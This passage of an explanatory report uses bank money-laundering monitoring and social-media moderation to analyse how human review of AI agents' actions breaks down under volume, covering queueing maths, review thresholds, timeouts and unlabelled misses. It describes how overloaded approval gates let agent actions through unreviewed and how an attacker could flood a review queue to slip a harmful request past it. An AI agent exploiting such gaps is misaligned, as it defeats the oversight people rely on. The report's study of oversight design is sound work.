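Banks can fairly reply that a suspicious activity report records a suspicion, and that they may never learn whether a crime took place. The 50% result shows that half the sampled transactions met the legal standard for a report, but it doesn't show that half involved laundering. Banks also have good reason to file reports of little use, because failing to file a required report can lead to a large fine, while filing a pointless one takes only some staff time. If police have to search through many marginal reports, a bank that carefully studies its 500 most worrying accounts might help them more than one that reports everything it can't explain.

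US regulators have moved some way towards this view. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking agencies told banks they need not document every decision not to file a report, which shortens each review. In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed a broader rule that would let banks move resources from lower-risk to higher-risk areas and spend less effort on "check-the-box" compliance. The proposal aims to give law enforcement the most useful information about the most serious threats.

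The proposal supports ranking cases by risk, but it doesn't justify basing the threshold on staff numbers. According to K2 Integrity, the text requires a bank to mitigate its money-laundering risks, "including by" directing more attention to higher-risk customers, so shifting attention is one way to meet the duty. A bank could assign all 30 investigators to its riskiest customers and still have too few investigators.

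The proposed limits on enforcement may matter more. Once a bank has properly set up its programme, its regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it, and would have to consult FinCEN first. Five years of concealed caps would presumably still count as that serious. Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine New Bottles* (2026) points out that a FinCEN director described a similar policy in 2014, promising action against "pervasive and systemic, or egregious, failures", and the U.S. Bank penalty came four years later. But a bank that quietly capped one query for a year might be harder to punish. *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reports a debate over whether the overhaul will make supervision smarter or weaker.

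None of this was final by late October 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), though the Federal Reserve had added a matching proposal in July. Regulators were still penalising banks and brokers under the existing rules. Holland & Knight (2026) describe a case against a brokerage, Canaccord Genuity, that closely resembles U.S. Bank's. Four employees with other duties were responsible for more than 100 surveillance reports, which contained thousands or millions of lines a year. They used arbitrary filters to reduce the number of alerts, and some key reports went unread for up to four years.

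### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

An organisation that oversees AI agents could easily repeat U.S. Bank's mistake. The bank had a scoring system, a fixed team and growing volume. The caps reduced compliance spending every year, and once the testing stopped, the bank had no record of the reports it was missing. A company that reviews only its agents' 360 riskiest actions a day has the same incentives, and it could use the same inexpensive test to find out what it is missing.

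Banking law specifies what a bank must report, so U.S. Bank's below-threshold tests uncovered breaches of a written duty, and an outside regulator could demand the bank's records. Companies that run AI agents, by contrast, have no general duty to review or report every suspicious action. A company that found half of its agents' near-threshold actions were harmful and then stopped checking might break no rule and have no examiner to question it.

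Banks also know more about what they are looking for than reviewers of AI agents do. Some laundering methods are decades old, such as structuring, where launderers split up cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. A bank can write a query for structuring and test whether its alert limit is sensible. Catalogues of agent failures are newer, and a change of model can introduce failures that no existing rule covers. Finding few problems in samples near the threshold is therefore less reassuring for agents, because more of the danger may lie in actions that the system wrongly scores as safe.

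U.S. Bank could re-analyse 1.7 billion deposit-account transactions because it had kept the records, and a company with complete agent logs could do something similar. The company would often get clearer answers, since a deleted database is easier to confirm than money laundering. Transaction monitoring happens after the fact anyway, and a report filed two years late may still help the police. But if the cap is on an approval gate, the unreviewed actions have already run, and reviewing them later won't restore a deleted database.

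The largest difference between the bank and a company running AI agents is growth in volume. U.S. Bank's officer expected alerts to rise by 47%, which a team of 30 could have matched by hiring about 14 people. A company whose agents take a hundred times as many actions as they did last year can't hire in proportion. If a regulator told it to match its staffing to its risk, it would have to run fewer agents or hand much of the reviewing to software.

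## What happens when cases arrive faster than they are reviewed

The thresholds described so far balance total review work against total reviewer hours over a day or a month. But escalated cases arrive irregularly, and some take much longer to review than others, so a queue can form even when reviewers have enough hours to finish everything. If they don't have enough hours, the queue keeps growing.

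### How long a case waits

Suppose one reviewer can finish 10 cases an hour, or one every six minutes on average. Utilisation, *ρ*, is the arrival rate, *λ*, divided by this review rate, *μ*. At 8 arrivals an hour it is 80%, so the reviewer is idle for a fifth of the time. Even so, the average case waits 24 minutes before the reviewer opens it, because several cases may arrive together, or one may take twenty minutes. The reviewer can't use idle time to work on cases that haven't arrived.

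The standard model assumes that cases arrive at random and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The mean wait is then

*ρ*/(*μ* − *λ*).

At 8 arrivals an hour, this gives a wait of 0.8/2 = 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, which is less than a fifth more, the wait is almost five times as long, at 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 hours, or 114 minutes.

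Under Little's law, the average number of cases waiting in a stable queue equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait. With 9.5 arrivals an hour and an average wait of about 1.9 hours, about 18 cases are waiting on average. A manager who usually sees 36 cases waiting, with 9 arriving an hour, can infer an average wait of four hours.

When 10 or more cases arrive an hour, the mean wait grows without limit. At exactly 10, the reviewer could keep up only by never being idle, but idle moments still occur. At 12, the backlog grows by about two cases an hour. After a 40-hour week, about 80 cases are waiting, and the next case to arrive will wait about eight working hours.

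For a team of *c* reviewers who share one queue, *SARC* uses the formula

mean wait = *P*/(*cμ* − *λ*),

where *λ* is the total arrival rate from all agents and *P* is the probability that a new case finds every reviewer busy. Writing *a* for *λ*/*μ*, and *ρ* for *a*/*c*, that probability is

*P* = *X*/(1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^(*c*−1)/(*c* − 1)! + *X*), with *X* = *a*^*c*/[*c*!(1 − *ρ*)].

With one reviewer, *P* equals *ρ* and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

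| Arrivals an hour per reviewer | Utilisation | Mean wait, one reviewer | Mean wait, ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 24 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 54 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 9.5 | 95% | 114 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 9.9 | 99% | 594 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 10 or more | 100% or more | no limit | no limit |

Ten reviewers who share a queue handle clusters of cases far better than one does, because long cases rarely occupy all ten at once. But they still can't keep up once utilisation reaches 100%, and a large team gets less warning before that happens. At 95% utilisation, the team's average wait is only ten minutes, yet about 5% more arrivals would overload it.

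Waiting time also depends on how much review times vary. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team that uses AI for its tasks. The AI reduces the average human time per task, but some of its failures return as rework, so a few tasks take very long and the average wait can rise. For one reviewer, the mean wait is *λ* times the average squared review time, divided by 2(1 − *ρ*). Suppose a summarising tool lets the reviewer finish 90% of cases in two minutes, while the other 10% take 35 minutes. The average review time falls from 6 minutes to 5.3, but at 8 arrivals an hour the mean wait rises from 24 minutes to 29.

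### Ways to deal with a backlog

When cases keep arriving faster than reviewers can handle them, some have to wait indefinitely or go without a proper review. An organisation can choose which cases these are, and its choice also determines who bears the consequences.

Making the agent wait is the safest option, but it delays the people who wanted the work done, most of whom are waiting for approval of something harmless. The queue's length is limited, because an agent that has stopped to wait doesn't escalate anything else. Suppose 20 agents each work for an average of an hour between escalations and share a single reviewer who handles 10 cases an hour. By Little's law, a full cycle of work, waiting and review takes 20/10 = 2 hours, so each agent spends about half its time stopped. With 40 agents, the cycle takes four hours and each agent is stopped for about three of them, so the extra 20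 agents don't increase the amount of work finished. The limit on the queue disappears if agents can start other tasks while they wait.

A time limit keeps the agent from waiting indefinitely, but the system then needs a default answer when no one has reviewed the request. *SARC* gives an example in which agents need approval for purchase orders of €50,000 or more, and the system refuses any order that no manager has ruled on within ten minutes. If the lone reviewer handled such requests, and the system removed those still unopened after ten minutes, 21% would lapse at 8 arrivals an hour and 33% at 12. Refusing these requests blocks legitimate orders, and the buyers' agents may ask again, which lengthens the queue.

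If the default is approval, the same third of the orders goes through without review, and the people harmed by bad orders bear the consequences. *SARC* rejects this default because it makes escalation pointless whenever reviewers are busy. An attacker could also exploit the default by flooding the queue with harmless requests to get a harmful one through. Turan lists flooding among the established attacks on human reviewers. Under either default, whether a person sees a case depends on when it arrives, regardless of its risk.

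*SARC* treats escalation as ineffective once the average wait exceeds the time in which someone could still undo the action. That test is too lenient, because many cases wait longer than average. With ten reviewers and 95 arrivals an hour, the average wait is just under ten minutes, but 36% of cases wait longer than ten minutes.

Dropping the oldest cases makes sense when reviews become less useful the longer cases wait. Lykouris and Weng assume that each social media post has a lifetime, after which users no longer see it. If an overloaded team reviews posts in order of arrival, the wait eventually exceeds this lifetime, and reviewers see only posts that no longer matter. Dropping those posts lets the team reach some others in time. But a leaked password doesn't expire on its own, and dropping the case leaves the owner exposed.

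Another option is to take urgent cases first. Suppose 2 of the 9.5 cases an hour are urgent. Urgent cases then wait about 7 minutes on average, and the others wait 143. The overall average is still 114 minutes, because reordering the queue doesn't increase the number of reviews. With 4 urgent and 8 ordinary cases an hour, urgent ones wait about 10 minutes and the ordinary queue keeps growing. If urgent cases fill all of the reviewer's time, nobody reads the ordinary ones, which queueing theorists call starvation. Lykouris and Weng describe one remedy from Facebook's review system, which is to guarantee each queue a percentage of reviewers' time.

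Shorter reviews can stop a backlog from growing, but the loss of quality is harder to see. At 12 arrivals an hour, cutting the average review from 6 minutes to 4.5 turns a backlog that keeps growing into a mean wait of about 40 minutes. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less often valid. Jarmak similarly argues that giving every agent action equal review preserves the appearance of scrutiny while each action gets less of it. For this reason, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking the time reviewers spend on a case and the share of planted errors they catch, as well as the age of the queue.

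Raising the threshold also leaves people exposed to harm from actions that no one reviewed. Its advantage over dropping old cases or approving them by default is that it removes the lowest-scoring cases from review first, and these are the safest if the scores are accurate.

### When a case should join the queue

Lykouris and Weng work out how such a threshold should change with the queue. In their model, the system keeps or removes each post as soon as it arrives and decides whether to send it to a human reviewer. The reviewer can later reverse the automatic decision, but any mistake continues to cause harm until then.

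Each post has a cost *c* for every period it stays up, which is positive if the post is harmful and negative if it is worth keeping. The system sees only what type of post it is. Keeping every post of that type costs an average of max(*c*, 0) per period, from the harmful ones left up. Removing them all costs an average of max(−*c*, 0), from the good ones taken down. The system picks the cheaper option, whose expected cost is *r*. If the post's lifetime is *ℓ* periods, leaving it to the machine costs *rℓ* in expectation. The system sends the post for review when

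*βrℓ* ≥ *Q*, with *β* = 1/√(*Kℓ*max).

Here *Q* is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, *K* is the number of types and *ℓ*max is the longest lifetime. To choose the next post, the system multiplies each type's queue length by how fast reviewers handle that type, then takes the oldest post from the type with the largest product.

One of their simulations has two types of post. If each post's lifetime is set to 500 periods, *β* is about 0.032. Posts of the first type are usually harmless, so *r* is about 0.08, and the system sends one for review if at most one other is waiting. Posts of the second type are almost as likely to be good as harmful. Their *r* is about 0.35, and the system keeps sending them until more than five are waiting.

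Queue length can serve as a proxy for the loss from delay because, by Little's law, the total time posts spend waiting equals the number waiting, summed over all periods. A larger *β* sends more posts to reviewers, which corrects more of the machine's mistakes but lengthens the queue. The chosen *β* balances the extra loss from uncorrected mistakes, which the proof shows is at most proportional to 1/*β*, against the loss from delay, which is at most proportional to *βKℓ*max.

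To judge the rule, Lykouris and Weng compare it with an idealised planner that has the same reviewers but knows every future arrival and staffing change, and reviews cases without delay. The planner divides time into windows of at most *w* periods and can't review more in a window than the staff could complete. Without the limit on window length, one window could cover a whole year, and the planner could use December's reviewers to read January's posts, long after those posts had expired.

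The rule's regret is its average loss per period minus the planner's. Lykouris and Weng prove that the regret is at most a constant multiple of

*w*√(*Kℓ*max) + *K*.

If posts stayed relevant for four times as long, this bound would roughly double. The paper also describes a setting in which every deterministic policy that depends only on the current queue has a regret of at least √*ℓ*max/6, so no such policy can improve on the square root in general.

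A fixed threshold can do much worse. Suppose there is only one type of post, one arrives each period, and reviewers can read half of them. A threshold on the type's score sends either every post to review or none. If it sends none, all the machine's mistakes go uncorrected, while the planner corrects half of them. If it sends every post, the queue grows until posts expire before anyone reads them. In both cases regret grows in proportion to the posts' lifetime.

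Sending a random half would avoid both failures in this example. In the simulation with two types, staffing alternated between nine reviewers and two. There, however, a policy that sent the ideal proportion of each type for the current arrival rates and staffing but ignored the queue still had much higher regret than the queue-sensitive rule.

### Whether there are enough reviewers

The theorem shows that a queue-sensitive threshold can be close to the best use of a given team, but not that the team is large enough. The rule is compared with a planner that has the same staff, so halving the team makes both perform worse and leaves the bound unchanged. Even a platform with no reviewers would satisfy the theorem, because its planner could not review anything either. In the simulation just described, the rule's regret stayed close to zero even though the staff had time to read only about 63%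 of the posts.

Wang and Rachev provide a test of whether review capacity is sufficient. An organisation sets a limit on the expected cost of errors in tasks left to the algorithm. This limit determines the highest permissible threshold, above which every task must go to a person. The organisation then averages this mandatory work over periods when the algorithm is reliable and periods when it is not. If the average exceeds what reviewers can finish, every policy must either let the queue grow indefinitely or break the limit on errors. A temporary excess is tolerable because the queue can shrink later.

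Wang and Rachev call a lasting shortage of review capacity a provisioning problem, which adjusting the threshold cannot solve. The organisation has to add reviewers or accept less work, which for agents means fewer actions. An organisation that passes the test has limited only the average harm per task, so total harm can still grow with the number of tasks.

One round of hiring may not help for long. *Flow-by-Flow* calculates that if the review workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the team postpones overload by ln 2/ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. If the workload doubles every year, doubling the team postpones overload by one year. Existing staff could take on the extra reviews, but they would have less time for other work. In *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, Herbold (2026) simulates software teams whose developers supervise agents, resolve the agents' escalations, and write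 code in the remaining time. On such a team, a longer queue means the developers complete fewer features and bug fixes themselves.

### Why unreviewed cases hide mistakes

When nobody reviews a case, it gets no label, which is a record of whether the action was harmful. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes the general problem, in which an earlier decision determines which cases get labels. Medical researchers have studied a version of it since at least 1983. If doctors give the definitive test only to patients who look ill at a first check, they cannot tell how many ill patients that check missed.

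The same gap affects cancer screening. As *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (2026) explains, a programme that follows up only positive results can compare two screening tests, but it can't work out what share of cancers either test catches. Complete records of the cancers found between screenings help to fill the gap. The equivalent for agents is the incident report, which works better for some harms than for others because someone will probably notice a deleted database, while a leaked file can go unnoticed for years.

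A rising threshold widens the gap. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) formalizes the loop described earlier, in which a system learns only from the cases that reach its threshold. If the threshold moves from 1% to 10%, the system no longer gets labels for actions that score in between. If those actions become more dangerous, perhaps because the agents have a new tool, their scores may stay the same, and in that case no reviewer will see the change.

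The count of detected errors can mislead in the same way. Suppose 5% of 1,000 submissions contain an error and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so they find 40 and miss 10. If submissions double and the detection rate halves, reviewers still find 40 but miss 60. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that institutions respond to the errors they detect, and in this case the number detected has not changed.

This also weakens a safeguard in Wang and Rachev's model, which lowers the threshold when the algorithm becomes less reliable. Wang and Rachev assume that the organisation knows when this has happened. They suggest monitoring for changes in the incoming tasks, which requires no labels. This can show that agents are doing something new, but someone still has to find out whether it is harmful.

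A queue-sensitive threshold has one advantage, which is that it falls in quiet hours, so reviewers label some cases they would not see in busy hours. An organisation can use these labels to estimate what it misses when it is busy, as long as its agents do similar things at both times. It loses this source of labels if case volume keeps growing and the review team doesn't, because the quiet hours disappear.

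Lykouris and Weng show that a system can go badly wrong if it reviews only the cases that seem most worthwhile today. They simulate a platform with long-lived text posts, half of them harmful, and short-lived videos, 95% of them harmful. The system doesn't know how harmful videos are, so it assumes that reviewing one would bring the largest benefit consistent with the evidence, which is a common way to encourage learning. But the videos arrive later and the queue of text posts is always longer, so reviewers always take text and review no videos in 100,000 periods. With no labels for videos, the system estimates their average harm as zero and leaves them up.

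Their solution is to reserve the single place mentioned earlier for a post that reviewers read mainly to improve later decisions. A post takes that place if the system can't yet tell whether posts of its type are harmful on average. Reviewers read it before anything else. These reviews take time from cases that look more urgent, but the number needed grows only with the logarithm of time, so they soon take up a small share of reviewers' time. The proof assumes that the average harm of each type of post doesn't change. An update to an agent's model could change which of its actions are harmful, and the system would then have to start learning again.

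Measuring how much the whole system misses takes more reviews. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a system that triages content for quality, estimates the miss rate by auditing some of the items the system passed automatically. If an item has probability *q* of being audited, each bad item found in an audit counts as 1/*q* bad items. The estimated miss rate is the weighted number of bad items among those passed, divided by the weighted number of all bad items found.

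In the worked example with a million actions a day, auditing a random 1% of those below the threshold would find about seven harmful ones, which implies about 700 in total below the threshold. Reviewers catch another 330 above it, so the estimated miss rate is 68%. But the audit would take almost 10,000 reviews a day, ten times what the team can do. If the team could set aside 100 reviews a day for the audit, it would find one harmful action about every two weeks. Using those 100 reviews on actions that score between 1% and 10% would find two or three a day, but would not show how many harmful actions score below 1%.

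## What content moderation shows about review at scale

Social media platforms have been short of reviewers for longer than any company running AI agents, and they publish figures on what they remove and restore. Lykouris and Weng cite figures showing that in 2023 Facebook's users made about 60 billion posts a month and the company had about 15,000 reviewers. That is four million posts a month for each reviewer, or about six for every second of the working day. If each reviewer read 500 posts a day, less than 0.4% of posts would be reviewed by a person. An earlier VentureBeat article, *Facebook's redoubled AI efforts won't stop the spread of harmful content*, also put the number of reviewers at about 15,000.

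Most posts break no rules, so counting only suspected violations is fairer. Facebook's owner, Meta, told its Oversight Board that it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day. The board is an outside panel that rules on difficult content decisions. If 15,000 people divided those cases, each person would have more than 6,600 a day and about four seconds for each one. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* points out that even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day.

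### How platforms choose what people review

Platforms commonly use the two thresholds described earlier and send posts that score between them to human reviewers. *How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020) explains that Facebook's reviewers used to take reported posts in chronological order. The company now ranks uncertain posts by how severe the harm would be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule.

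King and Gotimer give no formula, but multiplying the three factors shows why all of them matter. Suppose one post has a 60% chance of being an insult and will reach 50 people, while another has a 5% chance of encouraging suicide and will reach 10,000. The first will produce 30 harmful views on average and the second 500, and each of those 500 is much worse. The second post should go to a reviewer first, although it is probably harmless.

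This ranking reduced the influence of user reports. Meta says its reviewers once spent the vast majority of their time on posts that users had reported, many of them minor or clearly harmless. A report no longer guarantees human review, because software may decide the case instead. King and Gotimer also said reviewers would become less likely to read reports about less severe posts that few people were seeing.

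One weakness of ranking posts by spread is that a post may do most of its damage before anyone can see it spreading. Meta told the Oversight Board that posts get most of their views while they are fresh. Predicting a post's reach helps, but an AI agent's action can do all its harm at once. When it does, later signals can't help reviewers decide which agent to interrupt.

### When the reviewers went home

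In March 2020 the pandemic forced YouTube and Facebook to send reviewers home. This was close to a natural experiment, because review capacity fell for a reason unrelated to the platforms' views on risk. It was imperfect, since lockdowns may have changed what people posted and both companies were improving their software at the time.

In *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), YouTube described two options for enforcing its policies with fewer reviewers. The first was to limit enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle, so capacity would have set the threshold. This would have kept decisions accurate but left more harmful videos online. YouTube chose the second, which was to let software remove more videos without human review and accept that many of them would be harmless.

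YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June. YouTube's post says this was more than double the previous quarter's total, but The Jakarta Post's *YouTube video removals soar as software enforces rules* (2020) says it was nearly double. Removals of suspected extremist content and content that might endanger children more than tripled because YouTube accepted lower accuracy in those areas. Some of the videos showed innocent dares and challenges.

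Appeals against YouTube's video removals rose from 165,941 to 325,439, according to MyJoyOnline (2020), and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. YouTube therefore restored about 161,000 videos, roughly four times as many as in the previous quarter, TheWrap reported in *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

Those 161,000 videos were only 1.4% of all removals. The true error rate must have been higher, since some people with good grounds for an appeal never file one. But it was probably well below 50%, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. About two-thirds of the removed videos had ten views or fewer, according to figures in Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), so many owners may not have cared whether their videos stayed up.

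YouTube assigned extra staff to appeals. It also stopped giving accounts penalty strikes for videos that software had removed without review, unless it was very confident that the video broke a rule. In effect, YouTube moved some of its reviewers from checking videos before removal to checking complaints afterwards. This was a good use of scarce time, because half of the appeals changed the outcome. A company that blocks its agents' actions automatically could do the same, and the people who wanted the work done could appeal. But appeals reveal only false alarms, because nobody appeals when a harmful video stays up.

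Facebook also relied more on software, but it largely stopped offering appeals and gave its remaining reviewers the most serious cases. Users could register disagreement, though Facebook warned them that it probably wouldn't review the post again. Rosen (2020) said in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that the company still looked at many of these complaints and restored some posts. The official number of appeals fell almost to zero in every category, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020).

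The table shows how many pieces of content the company acted on in 2020. The last column, covering a period when some reviewers had returned, comes from Rosen (2020), *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*.

| Platform and type of content | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Instagram, child nudity and sexual exploitation | 1.0 million | 479,000 | 1.0 million |
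| Facebook, child nudity and sexual exploitation | 8.6 million | 9.5 million | 12.4 million |
| Facebook, violent and graphic content | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
| Facebook, hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

Instagram's actions on suicide and self-injury content fell by almost four-fifths and then recovered completely. Rosen's explanation is that the company depended heavily on people to review this material and to help its software find copies of it. This is more likely than a drop in harmful posts, which would have had to reverse just as reviewers came back. Facebook had prioritized these cases and says it still acted on the worst of them, but prioritizing them could not make up for the missing reviewers.

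Facebook's own count for suicide and self-injury fell too, from 1.7 million to 911,000. But it had already fallen from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019 to 1.7 million, and reviewers were absent for at most the final month of the quarter of that larger drop, so something other than the shortage must explain most of it. The rise in hate speech removals also had another cause. Rosen attributes it to better detection in English and new automation in languages including Spanish, Arabic and Burmese.

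The loss of appeals left mistakes in place. In the first quarter, Instagram restored about 16,200 posts on appeal that it had removed as child nudity or sexual exploitation, or 1.6% of removals in that category, according to figures from the digital rights group EFF. In the second quarter it restored ten. If it made mistakes at the same rate, more than 7,000 posts that an appeal would have restored stayed down, and their owners faced an especially damaging accusation.

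Facebook restored 533,000 posts it had removed as terrorist content, even though no one had appealed their removal, which suggests that staff found and reversed at least one large error. But it also suspended its estimates of how often users saw violent content and adult nudity, because it prioritized removal over measurement. Without those estimates, a drop in removals could mean either that there was less harmful content or that Facebook missed more of it.

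### A queue in which the harm continues

Meta's cross-check programme gives certain posts extra human review before the company removes them. It resembles an approval gate, except that the action awaiting approval is Meta's own enforcement. Posts stay up during the wait, so a backlog prolongs any harm they cause.

One part of the programme covers politicians, celebrities, business partners and others on lists that Meta keeps. When software or an ordinary reviewer finds that one of their posts breaks the rules, a regional team reviews it, followed by a more specialised team. A post can go through five reviews, including the first, before Meta removes it, but it stays up for good if any reviewer clears it.

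Meta aimed for the regional team to review these posts within 12 to 120 hours, depending on severity. The Oversight Board found that a final decision took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days.

Meta told the Board that the backlog consisted of posts it had judged likely to be low in severity, but at least one serious case also waited for review. The footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, and the video stayed up for more than a day, which Meta blamed on a backlog. According to press reports of an internal review, people viewed it 56 million times on Facebook and Instagram before Meta removed it. As the Board observed, it is hard to see how a working priority system could have left that post waiting.

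The second part of cross-check can cover anyone's post. A program picks out removals that are likely to be mistakes or would have large effects, suspends them and queues the posts for review. The regional teams must deal with the listed accounts first, so these posts get whatever time is left. If nobody reaches a post within two to four days, Meta carries out the original decision without further review.

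When reviewers did reach these posts, they found that about 80% broke no rule in early 2022, and about 70% a few months later. The rate for listed accounts ranged from 30% to 90%. Reviewing an ordinary user's post was therefore often more likely to change the outcome, yet listed accounts got priority for review. Because Meta ranked the queue, the posts that timed out may have contained fewer mistakes than the ones reviewers read. But the Board thought it highly likely that Meta was removing a significant number of permitted posts when reviews timed out.

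The Board found that Meta chose the accounts on its cross-check lists largely for business reasons, though Meta can fairly say that wrongly removing a president's post matters more than wrongly removing most other people's. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but supplied 42% of the posts reviewed through the lists. Cross-check therefore rationed review partly by who had posted, and the shortage of reviewers made the effect on everyone else worse.

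The Board told Meta to stop running the programme with a backlog, but not by raising the threshold for extra review or selecting fewer posts. Meta agreed, and promised to clear the backlog for listed accounts. It also said it might let those accounts' posts time out when volumes surged, as it already did with everyone else's. That would shorten the queue without changing the threshold, but some posts above the threshold would still get no extra review.

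### Meta's change of policy in 2025

In January 2025 Meta decided to focus its automated searches on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, and to rely more on user reports before acting on less severe ones. The company had concluded that it was removing too much. In its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes, excluding large spam attacks.

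Meta turned off some automated systems, raised the thresholds for removal on others and sometimes required several reviews before it removed a post. This looks like a policy decision to tolerate more minor violations in exchange for fewer wrongful removals. A shortage of reviewers doesn't explain it well, because extra reviews take more staff time. Meta also began to allow some posts that its rules on hateful conduct had previously banned.

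According to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025), Meta removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier. Actions on bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reported that the hateful conduct figure was the lowest since 2018.

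Meta says it halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States in the first quarter of 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75% by the middle of the year. Some of this reduction would have happened without any gain in accuracy, since a company that removes half as many posts will make about half as many wrongful removals. Accuracy also seems to have improved, though less dramatically. By the third quarter, more than 90% of Facebook's removals worldwide and more than 87% of Instagram's were correct, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

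These percentages count only posts that Meta removed. To measure what it misses, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, an increase of two or three views per 10,000. Meta attributed the rise in violent and graphic content partly to its work on reducing mistakes, and gave the same cause for a further rise in the second quarter.

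The policy let more violent content through but did not cause a general rise in harmful posts, since most other categories stayed roughly level. The prevalence of violent content on Facebook reached 0.19–0.20% in the third quarter, largely, Meta says, because it had changed how reviewers labelled the samples. It then fell to 0.15–0.16%, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attribute to adjustments in automated detection. By mid-2026 it was back at 0.20–0.21%, which Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes to real-world events. That is about three times the rate at the end of 2024, but nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the increase came from the policy, the labelling or real-world events.

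### Cutting reviewers because software can replace them

In 2020 the platforms had to use more software because they lost reviewers, but in 2026 Meta adopted better software and then chose to pay for fewer reviewers. It announced in March that it would rely less on the outside companies that supply them. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of these companies. Meta said its new systems, built on large language models, consistently did better than its existing methods, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026).

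By June, language models at Meta had taken over about half of the requests that people used to review, according to *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, which cites the Financial Times. The change could save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta planned to replace more than 90% of human review for some formats by the end of 2026, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

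In November Meta employees told the Guardian that "skeleton teams" were now moderating content. Some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to a passage quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). Employees also said that the AI systems missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

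Both accounts could be true. Suppose people are equally accurate in every language, and the software makes twice as many mistakes as they do in a tenth of cases. The software would still make 13% fewer mistakes overall if it made about 26% fewer in the other nine-tenths. A better average is therefore little help to someone posting in a language the software handles badly, and the most useful reviewers to keep would be those who speak that language.

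Meta's published figures show no general decline up to June 2026, though many of the employees' complaints may concern later months. About 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, and Meta credits language models with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook. Meta also said in March that it had started using AI to help measure prevalence. If the measuring software misses the same violations as the software that moderates posts, the figures will look better than they should.

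### Severe cases and the middle of the range

Severe harms mostly stayed at the front of the review queue, and Meta seems to have kept up its work on them in 2025 while relaxing other enforcement. Its reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house for such cases rose from over 1.7 million in the first quarter to over 2.6 million in the fourth. An increase in abuse could also explain the rise, so it doesn't prove that Meta caught a larger share, but it would be surprising if Meta had neglected severe cases too. Review of severe cases failed when they needed human reviewers and there were too few, as on Instagram in 2020, or when a famous account could keep a post online until a reviewer was free.

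The platforms rarely made everything wait for human review. YouTube removed doubtful videos without review, and Meta removes ordinary users' posts without review if they time out of cross-check. Facebook stopped doing most second reviews in 2020. The platforms did these things because they had too few reviewers, and the burden usually fell on people whose posts were harmless. The main exception is posts from listed accounts, where viewers and victims bear the burden while the posts wait for review.

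The 2025 policy shifted more of the burden to viewers, at least for violations of moderate severity. Meta may now leave a bullying post up until someone reports it, and software can decide the report. Meta also uses language models to remove posts from the review queue if the models classify them with high confidence as breaking no rules, which gives reviewers more time for likelier violations.

Over time, it can also become hard to tell whether a review practice comes from a shortage of reviewers or from policy. In August 2020, while many of its reviewers were still working from home, Facebook announced that it would use automation first for all types of violation. It had handled spam that way for years and might have extended the method even without a shortage. But the change outlasted the shortage, and by 2024 Meta was presenting it simply as a better use of its reviewers' expertise.

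Waiting for complaints works better for posts than it would for AI agents. Any viewer can report a public post, whereas an agent's mistake, such as a leaked file, may have no witnesses.

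## How volume changes the reviewer's judgment

A reviewer who has just approved sixty harmless commands is less likely to stop a harmful sixty-first, and a lower threshold for review sends people more harmless commands to approve. The worked examples so far leave out this effect. They treat all reviews as equally good, so a team that completes 1,000 reviews stops any harm in those 1,000 cases.

### One dangerous command in a long session

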